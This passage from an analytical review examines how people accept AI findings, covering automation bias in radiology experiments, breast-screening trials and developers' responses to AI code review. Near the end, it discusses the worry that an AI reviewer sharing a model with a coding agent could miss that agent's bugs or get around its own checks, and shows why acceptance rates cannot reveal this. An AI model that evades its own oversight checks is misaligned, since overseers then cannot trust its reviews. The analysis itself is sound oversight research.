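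The two results may differ because of how the researchers made the heatmaps. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had a senior radiologist draw theirs by hand. In Pesapane's study, the AI model produced the heatmaps but the researchers then altered its ratings, so a mismatch between the heatmap and the rating could have revealed some of the errors. When a real tool makes a mistake, its heatmap may well match the mistaken rating. The heatmap phase also came last, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

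Pesapane's team also tested whether it helps radiologists to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. In half of the altered cases, radiologists gave a rating first and could then revise it. Without heatmaps, they abandoned a correct rating for the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of these cases, nearly as often as they followed wrong advice that they saw before giving a rating. These reversals are stronger evidence of persuasion than agreement alone, because the radiologists had already rated the cases correctly. They also cast some doubt on whether an initial reading without AI, one of the study's recommendations, is a sufficient safeguard.

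### Experts who resisted wrong findings

Some experts are much harder to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless variations in anatomy as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it was 63% both times. Each percentage is based on 30 ratings, which is too few to show that very experienced readers are immune, and the AI's errors did mislead very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment.

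Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found that readers made fewer false alarms on healthy scans when the AI's wrong marks were visible than when they read the same scans without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had wrongly marked the scans of 14 healthy patients. Readers correctly cleared a median of 21% of these patients without AI and 39% with it.

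One explanation is that low suspicion scores may have reassured readers who had already noticed something odd. The AI marked any region that scored at least 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, and displayed the score beside the mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a healthy patient whose scan had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area on this scan without AI, but only two did with it.

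Even so, the readers still wanted to call back a median of 61% of these healthy patients. They had wanted to call back 79% without the AI, so the AI did not cause this. Both the readers and the AI classed the scans as suspicious. A high *f* can therefore arise without automation bias, and training people to be more sceptical of AI would not necessarily lower it.

Resisting bad advice also seems to take time. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists averaged 89 seconds on a mammogram when they gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion, compared with 79 seconds across all mammograms. The slower readers may also have been more careful in other ways, but practitioners with a long queue of findings may not have the extra time.

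### The effect of silence

The results are worse when the tool misses a problem. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied an older program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The study used 60 cases, 30 of which had cancer. The program had marked the correct place in 10 of the cancers, only the wrong places in 11, and nothing in nine. Twenty readers saw the scans with the program's output, and 19 others saw them without it.

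| Cancers | Called back by readers with the program | Called back by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked | 21% | 46% |

The difference for correctly marked cancers was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When Alberdi and colleagues excluded them, readers with the program called back 33% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it called back 54%.

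The researchers added the second group only because the first had done surprisingly badly, so they couldn't assign readers to the groups at random. The first group had also used the program in an earlier clinical trial, where the program missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them that this set would be different. Of the 10 who later completed a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful.

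That earlier trial had found that the program had no significant effect on the overall share of cancers that readers called back. An average can hide the effect of a tool's failure to mark some cancers if it misses few or helps with others. Relying on an absence of marks can also be reasonable. The program placed about two marks on a typical case, many of them distracting, so an absence of marks was more informative than a mark. On healthy patients with unmarked scans, readers with the program made fewer false alarms than those without it.

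Taib and colleagues found a similar effect with a modern AI system and with the same readers in both rounds. For 14 cancers that the AI had missed, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. All the readers used the AI in the second round, so the order could have influenced the result, but experienced readers seem unlikely to have become so much worse at finding these cancers in six weeks.

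Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers might miss cancers the program did not mark because they search an unmarked scan less thoroughly, or because they notice an abnormality and then dismiss it for lack of a mark. Eye tracking offers some support for the first explanation. Taib's readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers with AI and 0.47 without it. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reported that with AI they spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Their overall accuracy was higher with AI, so concentrating on the flagged areas was useful on average.

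The drop in Taib's fixation rate is small, though, and dismissal may explain more of the missed cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists assess 758 mammograms without AI and later with it. In the individual readings, the radiologists changed from flagging a scan to clearing it 168 times, but from clearing to flagging only six times. Nearly all the changes to clearing were to scans they had first rated in the ambiguous middle of the scale. About two-thirds of these changes were correct. After discussing the flagged scans together, the radiologists using AI missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23.

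An expert who has seen a tool's output is therefore not an independent check on its false negatives. Suppose a tool flags 80 of 100 cancers, a true recall of 80%, and radiologists then look for the 20 it missed. If they find 71% of them, as Taib's readers did without AI, they will add about 14 cancers, and the tool's recall will appear to be 80 out of 94, or 85%. If they find only 39%, they will add about eight, and its recall will appear to be 91%.

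### Code review and training on approval

Automated comments affect where programmers look too. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers. In one condition, the developers started from a ChatGPT review and could discard or rewrite its comments or add their own. Another condition simulated a future tool that correctly identified every important problem. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) summarises the findings as showing that starting from an AI-generated review was counterproductive, because reviewers concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere in the code.

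This does more harm when the tool's recall is low. Reviewers lose little by checking only what the automated review flags if it includes every important problem, as in the simulated condition. But if it includes only one of five serious bugs, they may fix that one and approve the code with the other four still in it.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training a model on human approval made people accept more wrong programs. The researchers also trained a model by rewarding only correct answers. This model became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, so approval alone would have given little sign of the improvement. On a question-answering task, the model learned to choose the right answer without learning to explain it well, so people often said they were unsure.

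### How well the results apply to everyday work

The tools in these experiments made far more mistakes than a hospital would tolerate. After the training set, 30% of the suggestions from Dratsch's purported AI were wrong, and Alberdi's program failed to mark the right place in two-thirds of the cancers. Researchers need many errors to measure *f* with a manageable number of participants, but frequent errors may change how people behave. Rainey's participants rated their trust in AI at about 4 out of 5 at the start and 3.3 after only three examinations each. Practitioners who rarely see a tool fail might trust it more, in which case these experiments would underestimate *f*. On the other hand, Dratsch's 10 correct suggestions at the start may have led participants to trust the later ones too much.

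Test sets also contain far more disease than ordinary screening does. To see how this can affect decisions, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared their results with the decisions radiologists had originally made about the same women. In ordinary screening, radiologists had called back 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. In the experiment, where half of the women had cancer, radiologists working without AI wanted to call back 81% and 33%. Nobody had told them how common cancer was, but they probably noticed and became more suspicious. The original radiologists could also see biopsy histories and reported symptoms, which could explain part of the difference.

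AI partly reversed the shift: with it, the radiologists wanted to call back 75% of the women with cancer and 14% of the healthy women. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match ordinary screening, so it flagged far fewer scans than the radiologists did. Such an experiment can therefore make AI appear to cause missed cancers when it is partly cancelling an effect of the test set. This does not explain Alberdi's result, because both groups in that study read the same cases.

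The experiments also differed from clinical practice in that no patient could go without treatment because a participant followed bad advice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues offered their volunteers a chance to win a conference ticket, and 43% of Rainey's participants viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of how much harm AI causes in practice.

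Experiments with unaltered tools are more realistic but reveal less about *f*. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, gave 10 radiology residents a commercial AI system and planted no errors. The residents rated 223 breasts without AI, and four weeks later saw their own ratings again alongside the AI's output. They changed 9.7% of their ratings. Among the breasts that a panel of experts considered suspicious, the share that residents also rated as suspicious rose from 72% to 82%. Residents could have kept a rating because they rejected the AI's output or because it already matched their rating, so the 9.7% is not an acceptance rate. No group reread the scans without AI, so the study cannot rule out that some of the changes would have happened anyway.

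## Breast screening studies that follow patients to a diagnosis

Breast screening programmes record which women are later diagnosed with cancer. Researchers can use these records to check many of radiologists' decisions about real patients.

### From a flagged scan to a diagnosis

Most programmes outside the United States use double reading, in which two readers examine each mammogram. If either finds something suspicious, the scan usually goes to a panel of radiologists, who decide whether to call the woman back. This step is called "consensus discussion" in Sweden, "consensus conference" in Germany and "arbitration" in Britain. Some British centres send every flagged scan to arbitration, while others send only those the readers disagree on. Women who are called back have more detailed imaging and, if the finding still looks suspicious, a biopsy.

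When an AI system joins the readers or replaces one of them, the panel accepts each of its findings by calling the woman back. Biopsies can confirm only accepted findings, so these studies are prone to verification bias.

Researchers can partly fill the gap by waiting for later diagnoses. Doctors diagnose interval cancers between screening rounds, usually because the woman has noticed symptoms. Next-round cancers are found at the following screening, two or three years later. In either case, someone may have missed the cancer on the earlier scan, or the tumour may have been invisible then or not yet have existed.

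Estimates of recall depend heavily on whether these later cancers count. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran an AI system from Google on past scans of 115,973 British women. The AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers that the programme had found at screening, but only 54.1% of all the cancers diagnosed within 39 months. The first human reader's recall on the 39-month measure was 43.7%. That measure includes some tumours that no reader could have seen. The 91.3% figure leaves out every cancer that the original readers and panels missed, so a tool could do well on it just by agreeing with them.

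### Flags from AI and flags from radiologists

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and a commercial AI system each read the scans of 55,581 women without seeing one another's verdicts. If any of the three flagged a scan, it went to a panel of two radiologists, who could see the AI's score and the areas it had outlined.

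The panels accepted a smaller share of the AI's flags, calling back 27% of the women it flagged and 40% of those flagged by at least one radiologist. But 7.8% of the women flagged by the AI turned out to have cancer, compared with 6.1% of those flagged by the radiologists. The groups overlap because many cancers were obvious to everyone, so separating the scans by who flagged them is more informative.

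The team did this in a second paper, which covered 54,991 women and appeared in the journal *Radiology* in March 2025. The percentages in the first two columns below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

| Who flagged the scan | Women called back | Cancer among those called back | Cancers per flagged scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% (86 of 1,886) | 22% (19 of 86) | 1.0% |
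| One radiologist only | 14.2% (263 of 1,858) | 3.4% (9 of 263) | 0.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% (244 of 632) | 25% (61 of 244) | 9.7% |
| Both radiologists but not AI | 57.2% (360 of 629) | 2.5% (9 of 360) | 1.4% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | about 28% |

The callbacks in the five groups add up to 1,353, although the stated total is 1,348. The difference is too small to affect the comparisons.

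Panels were three times as likely to call a woman back when one radiologist had flagged her scan as when only the AI had. But cancer was more than six times as common among the women they called back because of the AI as among those they called back because of a radiologist. Part of this difference arises because the panels were stricter with the AI's flags, so it doesn't show that those flags were six times as accurate. When a panel calls back only the women with the most suspicious scans, a larger share of them will have cancer than if it had called back more women from the same group.

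If the panels had called back 14.2% of the women flagged only by the AI, the same share as for women flagged by one radiologist, they would have called back 268 women instead of 86. If none of the extra women had cancer, the share with cancer would have been 19 of 268, or 7%. That is still about twice the 3.4% for the radiologists' flags, but no longer six times as high.

Dividing the cancers by all the flagged scans avoids this problem. The result is 19 of 1,886 for the AI and 9 of 1,858 for one radiologist, again a ratio of about two. With so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.9 to 4.6, so chance could explain the difference. The evidence is much stronger for scans with two flags. When the AI and one radiologist flagged a scan, 61 of 632 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 9 of 629 when the two radiologists flagged it and the AI did not. Panels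 nevertheless called back a larger share of the scans flagged by the two radiologists.

Ranking the sources of flags by acceptance therefore gave the wrong order, at least for scans with two flags, because false-finding acceptance (*f*) varied so much between sources. Panels called back 67 of the 1,867 women whom only the AI had flagged and who did not receive a cancer diagnosis, so *f* was about 4%. The same calculation gives 14% for flags from one radiologist, 32% for flags from the AI and one radiologist, and 57% for flags from two radiologists.

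These estimates of *f* are fairly reliable even though nobody did biopsies on the women whose flags the panels rejected, because cancer is so rare in these groups that a few undetected cases would barely change the estimates. Estimates of true-finding acceptance (*s*) are much more sensitive to undetected cases. If 0.1% of the 1,800 women whose AI-only flags were rejected had cancer, panels accepted about 90% of the AI's correct flags in this group, but if 1% did, they accepted only about half.

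### Why the panels trusted radiologists more

The panels knew whether a radiologist or the AI had flagged each scan. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that this "nudged" them towards rejecting scans that only the AI had flagged, because two radiologists had already found nothing in them. That would be reasonable if radiologists were much better than the AI at recognising normal scans. But scans flagged by only one radiologist had also been judged normal twice, by the other radiologist and by the AI. The panels gave less weight to the AI's negative verdict than to a radiologist's, and the cancer figures do not support this.

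AuntMinnie quotes another explanation from the second paper, that the scans flagged only by the AI may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. In that case, the panels would have rejected many of the same scans even if they had thought a colleague had flagged them. The trial can't separate the two explanations because the panels always knew the source of each flag. Either way, the problem is the opposite of the one in Dratsch's experiment, where radiologists followed wrong suggestions too readily.

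Rejecting flags was also an important part of the panels' job. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have increased flagged scans by 21% but reduced the number of women called back by 4%, while finding 261 cancers instead of 250. The panels dismissed most of the AI's false alarms, but the trial could not show how many cancers they also dismissed.

To estimate recall, the team planned to follow the women for 23 months and count the interval cancers. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that until then, the trial can compare how many cancers each combination of readers found but can't estimate any reader's recall. The AI flagged 246 of the 269 cancers found in the trial, or 91%. The total of 269 excludes cancers that all three readers missed and those that a panel dismissed.

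### Correct flags that panels overruled

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past scans from two London screening centres in the National Health Service (NHS). The women's outcomes were already known, so the researchers could count the correct flags that panels rejected. After exclusions there were 45,602 women, of whom 723 had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months of the scan. Screening had found 352 of these cancers at the time, 136 were interval cancers, and 235 were next-round cancers.

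The researchers compared two versions of double reading. One used the original decisions of both human readers, and the other replaced the second reader with the Google AI that Kelly and colleagues tested. Whenever either version required arbitration, a pair drawn from 22 experienced readers looked at the scan and made a new decision. The pairs saw the first reader's opinion, the woman's previous mammogram if there was one, and either the second reader's opinion or the areas the AI had marked. The pairs' decisions did not affect anyone's care.

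The table shows how many women each version would have called back before and after arbitration. Before arbitration, a flag from either reader counts as a decision to call the woman back.

| | Two human readers, before and after | One human reader and AI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
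| Next-round cancers | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| All cancers (recall) | 55.7% → 48.0% | 65.4% → 49.2% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the version with AI flagged about a third of the interval and next-round cancers, more than twice the share that two human readers flagged. Arbitration removed nearly all of this advantage, and Warren and colleagues concluded that using the AI as a second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

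The arbitrators did well, though, when judged by the number of correct decisions. In the version with AI, arbitration spared about 3,860 healthy women a callback and missed about 117 cancers, or one cancer for every 33 false alarms avoided. Of the AI's flags, the pairs rejected 2,307 on healthy women and 93 on women with cancer, so about 96% of their rejections were right. Of the 93 cancers, 13 were originally found by screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers.

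For the cancers diagnosed later, the pairs apparently couldn't tell the AI's correct flags from its wrong ones, although the 96% might suggest they could. The AI had marked at least one area on 28.3% of the scans from women with interval or next-round cancers, or about 105 women. The pairs overruled 80 of these flags, so about 25 women (24%) would have been called back. Of the healthy women whom the AI had flagged and whose scans went to arbitration, the pairs called back 817 of 3,124 (26%), so *s* was no higher than *f* for this group of cancers.

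The 96% is high because most of the flags that went to arbitration were wrong. If someone rejected three-quarters of these flags at random, most of the rejections would still be right. Warren and colleagues point out that only 584 of the 8,732 arbitrations in the study involved a woman with cancer.

By contrast, the pairs rarely overruled the AI on cancers that screening had originally found. The AI flagged about 332 of these, and the pairs overruled only 13. But the original readers and arbitrators had already recognised these cancers, so it's not surprising that similar experts recognised them again. A study that counted only these cancers would have put *s* at about 96%. An AI reader is useful mainly for finding cancers that people miss, and the arbitrators usually dismissed those.

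When both readers were human, arbitrators still dismissed about 60% of the flags on interval and next-round cancers, compared with about 75% with AI, so distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation. Subtle signs of cancer are hard to distinguish from harmless features, and arbitrators whose task is to reduce false alarms will tend to dismiss both.

Previous mammograms and stray marks may help explain why the pairs rejected some of the AI's flags. A previous mammogram was available for 75% of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with about half of all the arbitrations in the version with AI. The AI analysed only the current scan, but the readers may have judged a suspicious area harmless if it looked the same three years earlier. The overruled scans also had more marks in places where there was no cancer, an average of 1.27 compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. In a survey afterwards,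 15 of 21 readers said that they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options.

### When the AI marks the wrong place

Warren and colleagues checked whether the AI had marked the cancer itself. They asked experts outside the reading study to outline each cancer or, for those diagnosed later, the area of the earlier scan where it would appear. The experts could do this for 84 of the 93 overruled cancers. In 24 cases, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. In 20, it had marked the cancer and at least one other area. In four, the woman had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one but not another. In the remaining 36, every mark was in the wrong place.

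Whether the last group were correct findings depends on what a finding is taken to mean. If it means only that the woman has cancer, the AI was right 36 times and the arbitrators were wrong to overrule it. If it means that the marked area is cancerous, the AI was wrong, and the arbitrators, who saw nothing suspicious there, were right about that area. Similarly, in code review, a programmer who rejects a comment about a harmless line has not rejected a correct finding, even if the file has a serious bug elsewhere.

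A practical argument for scoring the AI by woman, rather than by marked location, is that a callback leads to more imaging, which might reveal a cancer the AI had not marked. But that would depend on how much of the breast the doctors examined, and the study could not test it because the women's care had already taken place.

Some flags on women with cancer will also be coincidences. The AI marked at least one area on 7% of the scans from healthy women. At that rate, it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers even if its marks had nothing to do with future cancers. It flagged 105, so it was clearly detecting something, but counting every flagged woman as a success includes some coincidental flags.

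Requiring the AI to mark the right location reduces the number of wrongly overruled flags from 93 to between 48 and 57, depending on how the nine cases without a known location are counted. It also cuts the AI's recall from 27% to 16% for interval cancers and from 29% to 15% for next-round cancers. In the larger set of scans Kelly and colleagues studied, the AI marked the correct breast in 88% of the interval cancers it flagged but the cancer itself in only 58%. The stricter count seems better for measuring whether findings are correct, because a radiologist can only check the area the AI has marked.

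In ScreenTrustCAD, by contrast, the AI had marked the right place in all 19 cancers that it alone had flagged. That is encouraging, but these were only the cancers in women whom the panel had called back. The panel would probably have rejected most flags in the wrong place, and those women would not have had biopsies. Warren and colleagues could find cancers where the AI had marked the wrong place because they knew the later diagnoses of women who had not been called back.

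The reference standard in these studies is also imperfect, because some of the next-round cancers may not have existed when the AI read the scan. In those cases, overruling the AI did not delay a diagnosis. The 93 overruled flags are therefore an upper limit on missed chances for earlier diagnosis, and the true number is probably lower.

### Alerts after a radiologist has found nothing

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed the use of AI at 12 screening sites in Germany. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women, and at least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 of them. It is one of the few studies to report both radiologists' acceptance of individual alerts and the diagnoses that followed.

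The software had a feature called the safety net. A radiologist first read the scan without marks from the AI. If the radiologist judged the scan normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then reject the alert or accept it, which meant changing the assessment. Scans with accepted alerts went to a consensus conference, which decided whether to call the woman back.

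| Stage | Number | Share of alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 2,233 | 100% |
| Accepted by the radiologist | 1,077 | 48.2% |
| Woman called back | 541 | 24.2% |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 | 9.1% |

A company could truthfully advertise that radiologists accept 48% of the alerts. Someone who mistook this figure for precision would overestimate the number of confirmed cancers fivefold. Using the conference's decisions instead would halve the acceptance rate but still leave it well above the share of alerts that led to a cancer diagnosis.

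The 9.1% precision is a minimum, because the radiologists rejected the alerts for 1,156 women and Eisemann and colleagues did not know how many of them had cancer. They left that to a follow-up after two to three years. The conference also decided not to call back 536 women whose alerts the radiologist had accepted. If 2% to 5% of the women in these two groups had cancer, the precision of the alerts would be 10.7% to 12.9%, still far below the acceptance rate.

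Missing diagnoses have a greater effect on estimates of how well the doctors handled the correct alerts. Under the first assumption, the process led to a callback for 86% of the women with cancer, and under the second, for 71%. The study's records fit either figure. Eisemann and colleagues say that the rejections could have been correct decisions that spared women unnecessary tests, or they could have been missed chances to find cancers early.

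The 9.1% also covers only the 2,233 alerts that were shown to radiologists. The AI classified 3,959 scans as suspicious enough for an alert, but the software showed an alert only if a radiologist using it had already judged the scan to be normal. Radiologists seldom judged obvious cancers to be normal, so the AI's precision across all 3,959 scans could be much higher.

An alert that is right about one time in 11 can still be worth showing. Radiologists had just cleared these scans, yet cancer was about 14 times as common among the women whose scans had an alert as among all women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues believe the programme would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers, although the second reader might have noticed some of them. The drawbacks were a median reading time of 99 seconds for scans with an alert, and 337 women who were called back but not diagnosed with cancer.

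A confirmed diagnosis does not show whether an alert helped the patient, either. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and sometimes never becomes dangerous. Finding one can spare a woman a worse disease later or lead to treatment she did not need. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the outcomes of the rejected alerts could help show which is more common, because those women went untreated.

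### Scans that the AI tagged as normal

The German software also put a "normal" tag on scans that it rated very unlikely to show cancer. Radiologists could see the tag before they opened the scan, which could make them less likely to find the AI's mistakes. In the AI group, 59% of scans had this tag.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor an alert. Reading tagged scans faster is sensible if the tags are reliable, but at this stage only the radiologists could catch a cancer the AI had missed, and they spent about half as long looking for one. Scans without anything suspicious are probably quicker to read even without a tag. The researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference the tags caused.

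Radiologists using the software found 20 cancers on scans it had tagged as normal, about 1% of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group. The true share of cancers that the AI wrongly cleared could be considerably higher, because neither number includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The follow-up period for most diagnoses was also too short to include interval cancers. As the British results showed, adding cancers diagnosed later can greatly reduce an AI system's measured recall.

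The group without AI provides a rough check. The researchers also ran the AI on these women's scans but did not show the results in the radiologists' usual viewer. Radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the AI would have tagged "normal" (2.3 per 10,000), and 20 among the 154,891 scans tagged "normal" in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000). If the two groups were comparable, radiologists who saw the tags found cancers the AI had missed at only a little over half the rate of those who did not.

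The groups probably weren't comparable. Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each scan, and some used the AI software for the scans it had tagged as normal, then switched to another program for the rest. They may also have switched when a scan with a normal tag looked odd, because for much of the study the AI software lacked a tool for enlarging all four images together. That would have moved some of the cancers into the group read without the AI software. Radiologists also sent almost the same share of these scans to a consensus conference with the AI software (5.2%) as without it (5.1%). If the tags had made them much less vigilant, the share with the AI software would probably have been lower.

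Eisemann and colleagues used statistical weighting to correct their main results for the radiologists' choices. After the correction, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with similar callback rates. The AI seems to have been useful overall, but these results don't show how many cancers radiologists missed because of the normal tags. The alerts could have helped them find more cancers than the tags caused them to miss.

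### Comparing interval cancers between groups

ScreenTrustCAD and PRAIM both left interval cancers to later analyses, but MASAI, a larger Swedish trial, has already counted them. MASAI randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading or to a procedure that used AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so a difference in interval cancers is evidence that one procedure missed more cancers than the other, even though some of the tumours were undetectable at the time of the scan.

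The results appeared in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). During two years of follow-up, according to ecancer, there were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the other group. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but HealthDay gives a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to test whether AI was worse than double reading by more than a set margin. It found that AI was not, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

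Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group, a recall of 80.5%, and 262 of 355 in the other group, a recall of 73.8%. Most of this improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. With the same 82 interval cancers but only 262 found at screening, its recall would have been 76.2%. If all the additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm.

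These figures describe the AI and the radiologists together. An interval cancer in the AI group could be one that the AI failed to mark, or one that it marked and a radiologist dismissed. A missed cancer lowers the tool's recall, while a dismissal lowers its acceptance rate even though the AI was right. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the AI marked on each of the 82 women's original scans and what the radiologists decided.

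## Records of how developers respond to AI code review

Programmers rarely get evidence as conclusive as a biopsy result about whether an AI review comment was correct, so companies and researchers rely mostly on what developers did after each comment. Code-hosting sites such as GitHub record these responses in detail.

### OpenAI's reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues reported that OpenAI's engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from the company's AI reviewer, and that more than 80% of the reactions people left on its comments were positive. Both figures could describe the same comments, because the first counts comments that got no response as rejected and the second leaves them out.

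The 52.7% also leaves out some of the tool's successes, because many OpenAI engineers run the reviewer on their own computers before they open a pull request. If they fix the clearest bugs at that stage, the comments that appear later will be more debatable, and developers will act on fewer of them.

OpenAI also compared responses by who wrote the code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so OpenAI wants to know whether the model misses its own mistakes or learns to get around its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this and that the two sets of pull requests may differ. They still conclude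 that the reviewer "remains similarly effective", and they think this suggests that oversight is not getting meaningfully weaker.

Comparing acceptance rates for comments on human-written and AI-written code can't show whether a model overlooks its own bugs, which is the main danger. The model posts no comments about bugs it misses, so developers have nothing to accept or reject. Suppose each kind of code contains 100 serious bugs, and the reviewer flags 60 in the human-written code but only 20 in the AI-written code. If half of its comments are right in both cases and developers treat them alike, the same share of comments will lead to code changes.

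The seven-point difference is also hard to interpret. If developers act on 70% of correct comments and 20% of wrong ones, the two rates imply a precision of 66% on human-written code and 52% on AI-written code. But precision could be 60% on both if developers act on 75% of correct comments about human-written code and 63% of those about AI-written code. Developers could easily act on a smaller share of correct comments about AI-written code, since someone who dislikes an agent's pull request can abandon it and ask for another.

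Trębacz and colleagues mention two pieces of evidence that bear more directly on missed bugs. They report that fewer merged pull requests have needed follow-up fixes, but they give no numbers, and better coding models could be part of the reason. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code.

### Four ways of counting acceptance

Researchers outside the AI companies have studied public repositories, but they have defined acceptance very differently. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classified developers' written replies to CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer with more than 200,000 installations on GitHub. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) checked whether code that reviewers suggested ended up in the project.

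In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), Sun, Kuang and colleagues studied reviewers that run through GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated tasks. They used language models to judge whether later edits fixed the problem described in a comment. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues counted a comment as resolved if someone had closed its discussion thread.

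| What counted as acceptance | AI comments studied | Rate for AI | Rate for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply showing that the developer would act | 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit | 36.4% | Not measured |
| Suggested code, or something close to it, in the merged version | 88,011 code suggestions from several agents | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Later edits that fixed at least one issue in the comment | 4,486 comments from four tools | 0.9% to 19.2% | 60.0% |
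| A closed discussion thread | 54,713 comments from Copilot, Cursor and Codex | 54.8% to 72.9% | Not measured |

Some of this variation comes from the tools. Many of the tools Sun and colleagues studied used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are a poor guide to current products. Two of the four tools also posted general comments on whole files, and developers had to work out which lines each comment referred to. Developers addressed 0.9% and 4.2% of the comments from these tools, compared with 6.5% and 19.2% from the two that commented on particular lines.

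The acceptance rate also depends on which comments are counted. CodeRabbit posted 332,693 comments in the projects that Lin and colleagues examined, but developers replied to fewer than one in ten, and the study covers only those. The 11,297 acceptances are 36.4% of the comments with replies and 3.4% of all comments. If developers had silently accepted every comment they didn't answer, the rate would be 94%. The replies are probably not typical, because a developer who agrees can just fix the code, while one who disagrees may want to explain why. CodeRabbit also stores developers' feedback for later reviews, which gives them another reason to answer its mistakes.

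Zhong and colleagues used a much stricter test, counting a suggestion as accepted only if a later commit changed the exact line and brought it closer to the suggested code, and the project merged the pull request without reversing the change. A developer who agreed about the bug but fixed it another way could therefore count as rejecting the suggestion.

A closed thread doesn't necessarily mean that the developer accepted the feedback. Developers can close a thread with one click without changing the code, and some projects require them to close every thread before a merge, whether or not they agree with it. Developers also sometimes accept feedback and leave the thread open, as they had in 114 of the 470 open-thread discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read.

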